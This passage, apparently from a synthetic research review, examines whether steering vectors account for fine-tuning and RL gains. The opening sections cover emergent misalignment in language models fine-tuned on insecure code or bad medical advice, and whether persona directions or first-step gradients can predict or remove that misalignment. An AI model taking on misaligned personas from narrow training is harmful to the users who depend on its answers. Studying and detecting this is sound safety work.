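Projecting the subspace out after training removed only 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). The developer's written forecast required at least half of the gain to disappear, so the dependence claim would have failed by that standard. Nadaf gives two possible reasons. The trained model may also express misalignment through other directions, or removing the subspace at three layers may be too weak an intervention.

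Soligo and colleagues removed far more, even at a single layer, but they used a direction taken from the misaligned model itself. The comparison is rough because the models and evaluations differ, but it suggests that a direction fixed before training captures only part of what the fine-tuned model uses, and that a direction taken from the fine-tuned model captures more.

Blocking every gradient update along the persona subspace made no difference to misalignment and didn't harm the narrow behaviour (81.9%, compared with 80.1% for the baseline). So fine-tuning can produce both behaviours without changing the weights along these directions.

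An invented example shows how this fits with the projection result. Suppose recklessness is the first entry of the residual stream at layer 18. Fine-tuning makes layer 10 add 2 to the second entry, and a frozen layer in between adds half of the second entry to the first. The first entry at layer 18 ends up 1 higher, although no update wrote to it. Filtering the weight gradient doesn't prevent this increase, but setting the first entry to zero at layer 18 removes it. Soligo and colleagues' figures of 0.04 at the adapter and 0.42 downstream are consistent with this mechanism.

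When Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace, at most 12 directions out of 5,120, the model still gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time, although it learned the narrow behaviour less well (50.7%). He warns against treating the projection and gradient experiments as one operation applied in two places, because he trained seven kinds of weight matrix in the first and only two in the second.

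The gradient result doesn't refute the direction claim, which is about activations. It does mean that fine-tuning can strengthen the steering direction in what later layers respond to, even if the weight updates don't write along that direction. A developer who checks her forecast by looking for her vector in the LoRA matrices could therefore wrongly conclude that the model learned the behaviour through a different direction.

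The same gap makes the behaviour hard to edit out of a finished model. In the published misaligned models, 0.3% of the weight change by size lay along the persona subspace, and subtracting that part didn't reduce misalignment. Nadaf also edited one model so that its weights couldn't write along the subspace, then steered the model. It became misaligned at the same steering strength as before the edit. When he extracted the persona directions again, about 97% of what he found lay inside the subspace he had blocked.

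These results all come from one author and one 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA. Nadaf extracted the subspace from an instruction-tuned model, so the work can't show whether pretraining or later safety training created the subspace.

### When the training method changes the direction

When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family on insecure code, rank-one LoRA moved the model towards their misalignment direction and full fine-tuning moved it away. Raising the LoRA rank from 1 to 64 reduced misaligned answers from 10.4% to 1.3% and the cosine between the shift and the direction from 0.17 to 0.05.

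As a control, LoRA fine-tuning on secure code gave a cosine of about zero, compared with 0.11–0.15 for rank-32 LoRA on insecure code, so the movement along the direction came from the bad examples. The comparison slightly favours LoRA, because the direction came from models that LoRA had misaligned. Over four runs, full fine-tuning gave average cosines of −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code, so the negative value was a side effect of full fine-tuning and had little to do with the security holes.

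Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it uses a bad persona the model already has, while full fine-tuning can build the skill directly. This fits their rank results in the 32B model, but in the 7B and 14B versions, LoRA on insecure code produced little misalignment at any rank. The account also needs an extra assumption to explain why training on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned even under full fine-tuning. They propose that such advice is closer to the bad persona to begin with, but their direct geometric measure of distance only weakly distinguished the datasets.

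As mentioned earlier, steering away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on medical advice roughly doubled misalignment. Stronger steering made it worse. In one run, steering raised the misalignment rate from 24.0% to 37.8%, and doubling the strength raised it to 51.2%. Steering towards the direction while fine-tuning on insecure code produced no more misalignment than steering in a random direction. A vector that induces a behaviour when added to a finished model can therefore fail to teach that behaviour when added during training.

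Nadaf argues that steering away backfired while projection worked because they are different kinds of intervention. On this view, training compensates for the subtraction. In support, he notes that projection reduced misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's model trained on medical advice. But they projected the direction out of a 32B model after training and steered a 7B model during training, so timing or model size could also explain the difference. Nadaf's projection during training is a better comparison, although he used LoRA. The missing experiment is projection during full fine-tuning on medical advice.

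### The first gradient step as a rival predictor

The steering test ignores the training data, so a predictor based on the data might do better. Nadaf tested one that needs only the gradient from a single batch of 64 training examples. For each test question he chose one misaligned answer and one aligned answer, and defined the margin

M = log P(misaligned answer) − log P(aligned answer)

The first step of the Adam optimiser moves every weight by about the same amount, so only the sign of each gradient entry matters. If L is the training loss, the step points along

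u = −sign(∇L)

and the predicted change in the margin, per unit of step size, is

R = ∇M · u

A positive R means that the first step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one.

Nadaf then fine-tuned on insecure code and, separately, on the same code presented as educational material. He measured the margin at six points up to step 375. Across 75 groups of questions, R correlated with the actual change at r = 0.77 to 0.80. The correlation was present by step 20 and did not get stronger.

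Most of this success does not depend on the content of the training data. Suppose R is 1, 2 and 3 for three questions under both datasets, and both fine-tunes raise the margins by 10, 20 and 30. R then correlates perfectly with the increases, but only because it identifies which questions' margins are easy to raise. Nadaf's data are much like this. The readings for the insecure and educational code had a correlation of 0.99 across questions, and the reading for one dataset predicted the effect of the other nearly as well as its own. By step 375, the average margin had risen by 39.5 (in natural-log units) with insecure code and by 35.0 with educational code.

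A first training step on harmless chat pointed more strongly towards misalignment than one on insecure code, with cosines to the gradient of the margin of 0.024 and 0.019 respectively. The cosine was only 0.003–0.004 for the total weight changes of the three published misaligned models. Screening by this measure would therefore have ranked harmless chat as more dangerous than insecure code or any of the three models.

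A small part of the reading does depend on the data. For the same question, insecure code usually gave a higher reading than the matching educational code (in 69% of the groups), but the difference was only about 7% of the level they shared. The models' answers reversed the expected order, with insecure code leading to 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and educational code to 4.5–8.0%. So the first-step measure is better than the steering test at predicting which answers will change, but it is little help in predicting whether a dataset will cause misalignment, and it doesn't identify a direction that a developer could check afterwards.

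Drake and Eberstadt combined the two approaches by measuring how the training loss changes when the model is steered slightly along the misalignment direction. The subliminal learning study made a similar check and found that adding the teacher's vector lowered the loss on the teacher's numbers. In the 32B starting model, the slope on insecure code was −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. The slope on secure code was −0.37, so most of this effect was again not specific to insecure code. In the 7B model, where LoRA on insecure code caused little misalignment, the slope was close to that of a random direction.

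Drake and Eberstadt also compared four kinds of bad data under full fine-tuning. Ranking them by the size of the slope gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the misalignment they caused, from insecure code (0.1%) through sports and financial advice to medical advice (21.7%). Four items would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24. More importantly, the slopes were measured after training, so they help explain the misalignment but have not yet been shown to predict it. Even the explanation fails for the 7B model, where bad medical advice misaligned about 24% of answers although the slope after training was small.

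## Reasoning and reinforcement learning: how much of the gain a vector recovers

Researchers have trained constant vectors that raise a model's mathematics scores almost as much as retraining all its weights does. This seems harder than inducing a character trait with a constant vector, because a trait affects every answer in much the same way, while the right next step in mathematics depends on the problem.

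Most of this work uses reinforcement learning (RL) with a checkable reward. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. A vector's share of the gain is its improvement over the starting score divided by the improvement from full training. This is the ratio R from the second check after training, except that any vector can replace the fine-tuning shift.

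Even if a vector recovers 100% of the gain from full training, that doesn't show that the two models work in the same way. Full training and the vector could each raise a score from 40 to 60 out of 100 without having any newly solved problems in common.

### Vectors trained with a mathematics reward

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze a model's weights and used RL to train one vector per layer. The vectors added about 0.0016% to the parameter count of an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers report that the vectors matched the accuracy of full RL training.

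The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks from *Think small*, a poster by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues. Each model has two trained scores, one for the vectors and one for full training, listed by size rather than by method. The last column divides the smaller gain by the larger, which gives the lowest share of the full-training gain that the vectors could have recovered.

| Model | Start | Lower trained score | Higher trained score | Smaller gain / larger gain |
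|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.6 | 33.9 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 22.7 | 23.2 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 100% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, but its total gain was small, so a difference of 2.4 points is a large share of it. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at only 0.3, perhaps because it rarely gave answers in a form the marking program accepted. If so, much of its gain came from learning the format.

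### The share depends on the starting score

The follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), reports two scores for each starting model, one from sampling each token according to the model's probabilities and one from always choosing the most likely token (greedy decoding). The trained models were all scored with sampling. The table shows each share of the gain calculated from both starting scores.

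| Model | Change to the starting model | Score | Share of gain over sampled start | Share of gain over greedy start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Greedy decoding only | 24.8 | 36% | 0% |
| | Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 51% | 24% |
| | Vector at layer 14 | 40.0 | 87% | 80% |
| | Vectors at every layer | 42.9 | 97% | 95% |
| | Full RL training | 43.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Greedy decoding only | 21.5 | 67% | 0% |
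| | Vector at layer 9 | 24.7 | 88% | 65% |
| | Vectors at every layer | 25.8 | 96% | 88% |
| | Full RL training | 26.4 | 100% | 100% |

Without any training or vector, greedy decoding recovers two thirds of Llama's gain over its starting performance under sampling. Much of RL's effect on Llama may therefore have been to make the model choose its most likely tokens more often. Sinii and colleagues suspect that a vector at a single layer can't do this well enough on its own. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, several single-layer vectors matched the full set.

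### One word at the last layer

A vector at the last layer acts directly on the scores for the next token, because no later layer can process it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised the probability of the token "To" most, mainly at the start of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the start of the unmodified model's answers, accuracy rose by 10–11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector and more than a third of the gain from full training. This probably helps because "To" begins sentences such as "To find the area, we first...", which commit the model to working through the problem.

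In Llama the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. Under greedy decoding, adding the word worked better than the vector, probably because the vector keeps pushing the model towards "Step" for the rest of the answer.

Most of the last-layer vector's effect came from one word that the model could already continue from, so its 51% share of the gain does not show that it captured half of the model's new reasoning ability.

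### The penultimate layer

The vector at the second-to-last layer had a larger effect, and it could be traced because it still passed through only one block. In Qwen, Sinii and colleagues added it after that block's attention step, so that attention never received it, and it kept over half of its gain, mostly through the MLP. Adding the vector to the queries or keys of any single attention head had little effect, but adding it to the values of one particular head recovered the rest of the gain.

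That head doesn't need to attend to anything in particular. It outputs an average of the values vⱼ, with attention weights aⱼ that sum to one. Adding the same c to every value gives

Σ aⱼ(vⱼ + c) = Σ aⱼvⱼ + c

whatever the weights are. The head simply passes on a constant, which then reaches the MLP. A vector trained directly after the attention step worked equally well.

The penultimate vector also made "To" more likely, along with words about procedure ("calculations" in place of "solution"), newlines and Python comment markers. The result was less clear in Llama, where skipping attention preserved about 70% of the gain and no single head accounted for the rest.

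### Different layers, different vectors

Sinii and colleagues found that vectors at most layers gave similar scores, but the shift that an early vector caused at later layers was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained there. At the output, the average shifts from all but the last layer's vector had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. The last layer's shift had a cosine of around 0.21 with the others. A vector and a fine-tuning shift can therefore point in different directions in the middle of the network and still have similar directions at the output.

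They also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither did as well. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 barely worked, scoring about 21, compared with 35.5 at layer 22 and 38.2 at layer 25. The researchers traced this to a normalisation step in layer 25. A developer who tried only layer 23 would have recorded a failure unrelated to what the model can learn.

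The full sets of vectors partly transferred between related models. The table gives the gain a model got from a related model's vectors as a share of the gain it got from its own.

| Family | Base model's vectors in the instruct model | Instruct model's vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 28% |

A forecaster needs vectors to transfer from the base model to the instruct model, and here that worked better than the reverse. For refusal, base-to-instruct transfer had only limited success. Sinii and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning largely preserves the directions that improve mathematics. Part of the transfer may come from simpler effects, since making "To" or "Step" more likely could help any model that can continue well from those words. Transfer also sometimes lowered scores. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B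 reduced the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by about a third as much as that model's own vectors raised it.

### Can a vector only amplify what is there?

Sinii and colleagues describe a widespread view that steering vectors amplify existing computations without adding new ones. If that view is right and a vector recovers a large share of the gain from RL, then RL taught the model little that was new.

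The assumption is plausible but unproven. Dubiński and colleagues' single vector stored part of a random network's function. One vector per layer in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has more capacity, with 131,072 adjustable numbers (32 layers of 4,096 each).

Better support comes from the behaviour of base models. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, review studies in which base models sometimes matched or beat their RL-trained versions when allowed many attempts at each problem. In those cases, the base model could already produce the correct answers, and RL made them more frequent. This evidence doesn't depend on any view of what vectors can do.

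### Backtracking: a failed test and a reused direction

A direction can also fail the steering test in the base model and still steer the fine-tuned model. Reasoning models often stop, write something like "Wait" and try another approach, which is called backtracking. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), vectors made two fully trained reasoning models backtrack more or less often. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues looked for the backtracking direction in the base model.

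The study compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version fine-tuned to reason. Both models were given the same reasoning texts. For each model, the contrastive vector was the average activation 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking minus the average over the full texts. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

Adding the base model's vector at layer 10 increased the reasoning model's backtracking about as much as adding the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a direction the base model already had.

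The steering test fails on the base model, so a developer who ran it before fine-tuning might have predicted that fine-tuning would not involve the direction. She would have been wrong, because the fine-tuned model responds to it. Ward and colleagues used texts from the finished reasoning model, but a developer who trains on a teacher's reasoning already has the teacher's texts and could compute a similar vector from them before fine-tuning.

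The vector did more than make "wait" or "but" more likely as the next word. It outperformed several controls, including vectors for other stages of reasoning, although random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction represents a more abstract concept that the two models use differently. If the concept were doubt, for example, steering might have made the base model more doubtful without making it write "wait" or "hmm", the only words their measure counted.

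They didn't test whether ordinary backtracking depends on the direction. The direction was active in many contexts and didn't reliably predict when the model backtracked, so they think it may be one of several triggers. They also studied only one pair of models.

Training may have changed only how later layers respond to the direction, as with the models that learned to report injected vectors. That would count as a new route under the scoring rule, even though the model had reused an old direction.

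### When to reason

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a hybrid in which the base model writes the text, vectors trained in the base model induce particular kinds of reasoning, and a classifier built from the reasoning model determines when to apply each vector. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, report that this hybrid closes most of the gap to RL-trained reasoning models.

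The hybrid's vectors are trained, which matters because Ward and colleagues' contrastive vectors had failed in a base model. A small network, also trained on the tokens where the two models disagree, sets each vector's strength. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, even random directions did well once their strength could vary with the input. The hybrid's success is therefore evidence about its directions only if random directions with the same timing do worse.

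Harrasse and colleagues found that reasoning fine-tuning also changes how a model's activations develop over a long answer. They recorded the activation at the end of each sentence and fitted a statistical model that switches between a few states, each with its own rule for what comes next. They measured how far the switching departed from random. This measure rose from 0.48 to 0.60 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.39 to 0.61 in a small Qwen model, and also rose in the two larger pairs. The difference remained when they kept only problems that both models in a pair had solved.

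Each model wrote its own answers, so some of the difference may come from the texts. Still, two models with equal scores could organise their reasoning differently. To test whether Sinii and colleagues' vectors reproduce the change, one could fit the same statistical model to answers from a base model with those vectors added.

### Image and video generators

Meral and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison so far on models that produce images and videos. These models start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a prompt. RL can train them to render text correctly, include the right objects or produce images that people prefer.

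The researchers added constant vectors to the outputs of the starting model's blocks. The vectors varied between blocks, between early and late steps, and with other fixed settings, but not between prompts. The researchers compared two ways of getting these vectors from an RL-trained model. One averaged the changes in activations, which gives the fine-tuning shift. The other used gradient descent, without the reward, to fit vectors that made the starting model's predictions match the trained model's.

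| Model | What RL rewarded | Share from averaged shift | Share from fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M (images) | Human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, free to drift further from its start | Human preference | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Rendering text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | Composing objects | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev (images) | Human preference, first measure | 64.7% | 90.0% |
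| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference, second measure | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | Human preference | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Solving visual tasks | 60.8% | 89.8% |

A low R from the averaged shift doesn't rule out a better constant vector. The averaged shift did badly at rendering text, although a constant vector for the task existed. A developer who relied on the second check after training would have measured R at 21.5% and might have concluded that most of the gain needed changes that depend on the input.

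The text vectors also show that a cosine can be a poor guide to what training learned. One fit, which started from the averaged shift, ended with a cosine of 0.97 to it. Yet in the main fit, the part perpendicular to the averaged shift kept 96% of the gain. A second fit, which started from zero, worked about as well, but its cosine with the first was only 0.33. The change training made to the first had a cosine of 0.90 with the second, so both runs had learned much the same thing from different starting points.

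### Is it the same mechanism?

Meral and colleagues compared individual cases as well as scores. In text rendering, the fitted vectors solved 75.3% of the cases that the starting model failed and the RL-trained model solved. The RL-trained model solved 71.6% of those cases when rerun from different noise, so the vectors reproduced its successes about as well as a rerun did.

The vectors also reproduced RL's side effects. RL for human preference reduced colour variation to 0.550 of its original level, and the vectors reduced it to 0.542. The variety of images for a single prompt fell to 0.517 with RL and 0.522 with the vectors. These close matches are unusually good support for the completeness claim.

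To find out how a constant vector could help with prompts that call for different words, they gave the parts of SD3.5-M that draw the image only the unsteered model's representation of the prompt. The vectors then kept 20.5% of their gain in text rendering, and the RL-trained model kept 26.4%. Both the vectors and RL training evidently change how the model represents the prompt, and the frozen network turns that representation into the particular words requested. The RL-trained model kept 95.2% of its gain when given the prompt representation from the model steered with text vectors, but only 44.0% when given the one from the model steered with human-preference vectors.

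As a control, Meral and colleagues replaced part of the RL update with random numbers and fitted vectors to the result. On the preference task, vectors reduced the error in matching the random version by 44.0%, compared with 86.5% for the real update. So the real update was much closer to a constant shift than the random version was.

The paper does not claim that the RL-trained models need these vectors. Only two of the six video models it examined clearly improved with RL, so the evidence on video is limited.

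### Fitted vectors and vectors trained alone

Fitted vectors, like the fine-tuning shift, are available only after fine-tuning, so they can't be used to forecast its result. Meral and colleagues also trained vectors from zero using only the reward. These vectors achieved 104.6% of the gain from ordinary RL on text rendering and 103.6% on human preference.

A developer could make vectors of this kind before full training, as Sinii and colleagues did for mathematics. This would show that adding a constant vector is enough to earn the reward, but not that full training will learn that vector. The two runs took 123 and 183 GPU-hours, which is a lot for a steering test. A contrastive vector takes far less compute, but these experiments don't show that it would work as well.

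### The training method or new content?

Constant vectors did less well when supervised fine-tuning had taught the model a new subject. Meral and colleagues invented six people and used DreamBooth to fine-tune FLUX.1-dev on ten pictures of each. They then fitted vectors to each fine-tuned model. The vectors recovered 68–83% of the gain in likeness, measured by a face-recognition system. The resulting images often had the person's general look but showed someone else.

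A LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered 81–91%, which was 8–14 points more than the vectors for each person. It also fell short of full recovery, so the small number of parameters explains part of the vectors' shortfall. The remaining difference comes from LoRA's ability to vary its effect with the input, which a constant vector lacks. After RL, a LoRA of this size had no detectable advantage over the vectors on any model tested, and it did worse than them on Wan2.1.

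The RL runs improved skills that the models already had to some degree, while the supervised runs taught faces that the model had never seen. Because the training method and the novelty of the material changed together, the comparison does not establish that RL steers existing abilities while supervised training builds new ones.

RL also limits how new the learned behaviour can be. Sinii and colleagues weight each answer by its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. For a problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts, this happens about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶). So RL mostly strengthens what the model can already produce, much as RLHF failed to restore refusals in models that hardly ever refused.

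Difficulty alone doesn't seem to stop a constant vector from recovering most of RL's gain. On prompts for composing objects, which the starting model got right only 14.9% of the time, the fitted vectors recovered 97.7% of the gain. A constant vector can also match supervised training, as Wang and colleagues' trained vectors did with supervised LoRA on risk preferences. Both results suggest that whether a constant vector is enough depends more on whether training teaches new content than on the training method. But Adila and colleagues' vectors trailed supervised fine-tuning on nested list operations, which teach no new subject, so new content can't be the only reason constant vectors fall short.

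On this account, the developer's cautious model is a fairly good candidate for a constant vector, because it already makes some safe choices before training. Even if a suitable one exists, it may differ from the contrastive vector she saved.

Separating the two explanations would take two more experiments with the image model. In the first, DreamBooth would teach it a new name for a celebrity it can already draw. In the second, RL would reward it for drawing pictures that resemble an invented person. The reward could rise gradually with the likeness, so RL could strengthen partial resemblances before any picture was right. If a constant vector falls short because it can't supply new content, the vectors should recover nearly all of the gain in the first experiment but not in the second.
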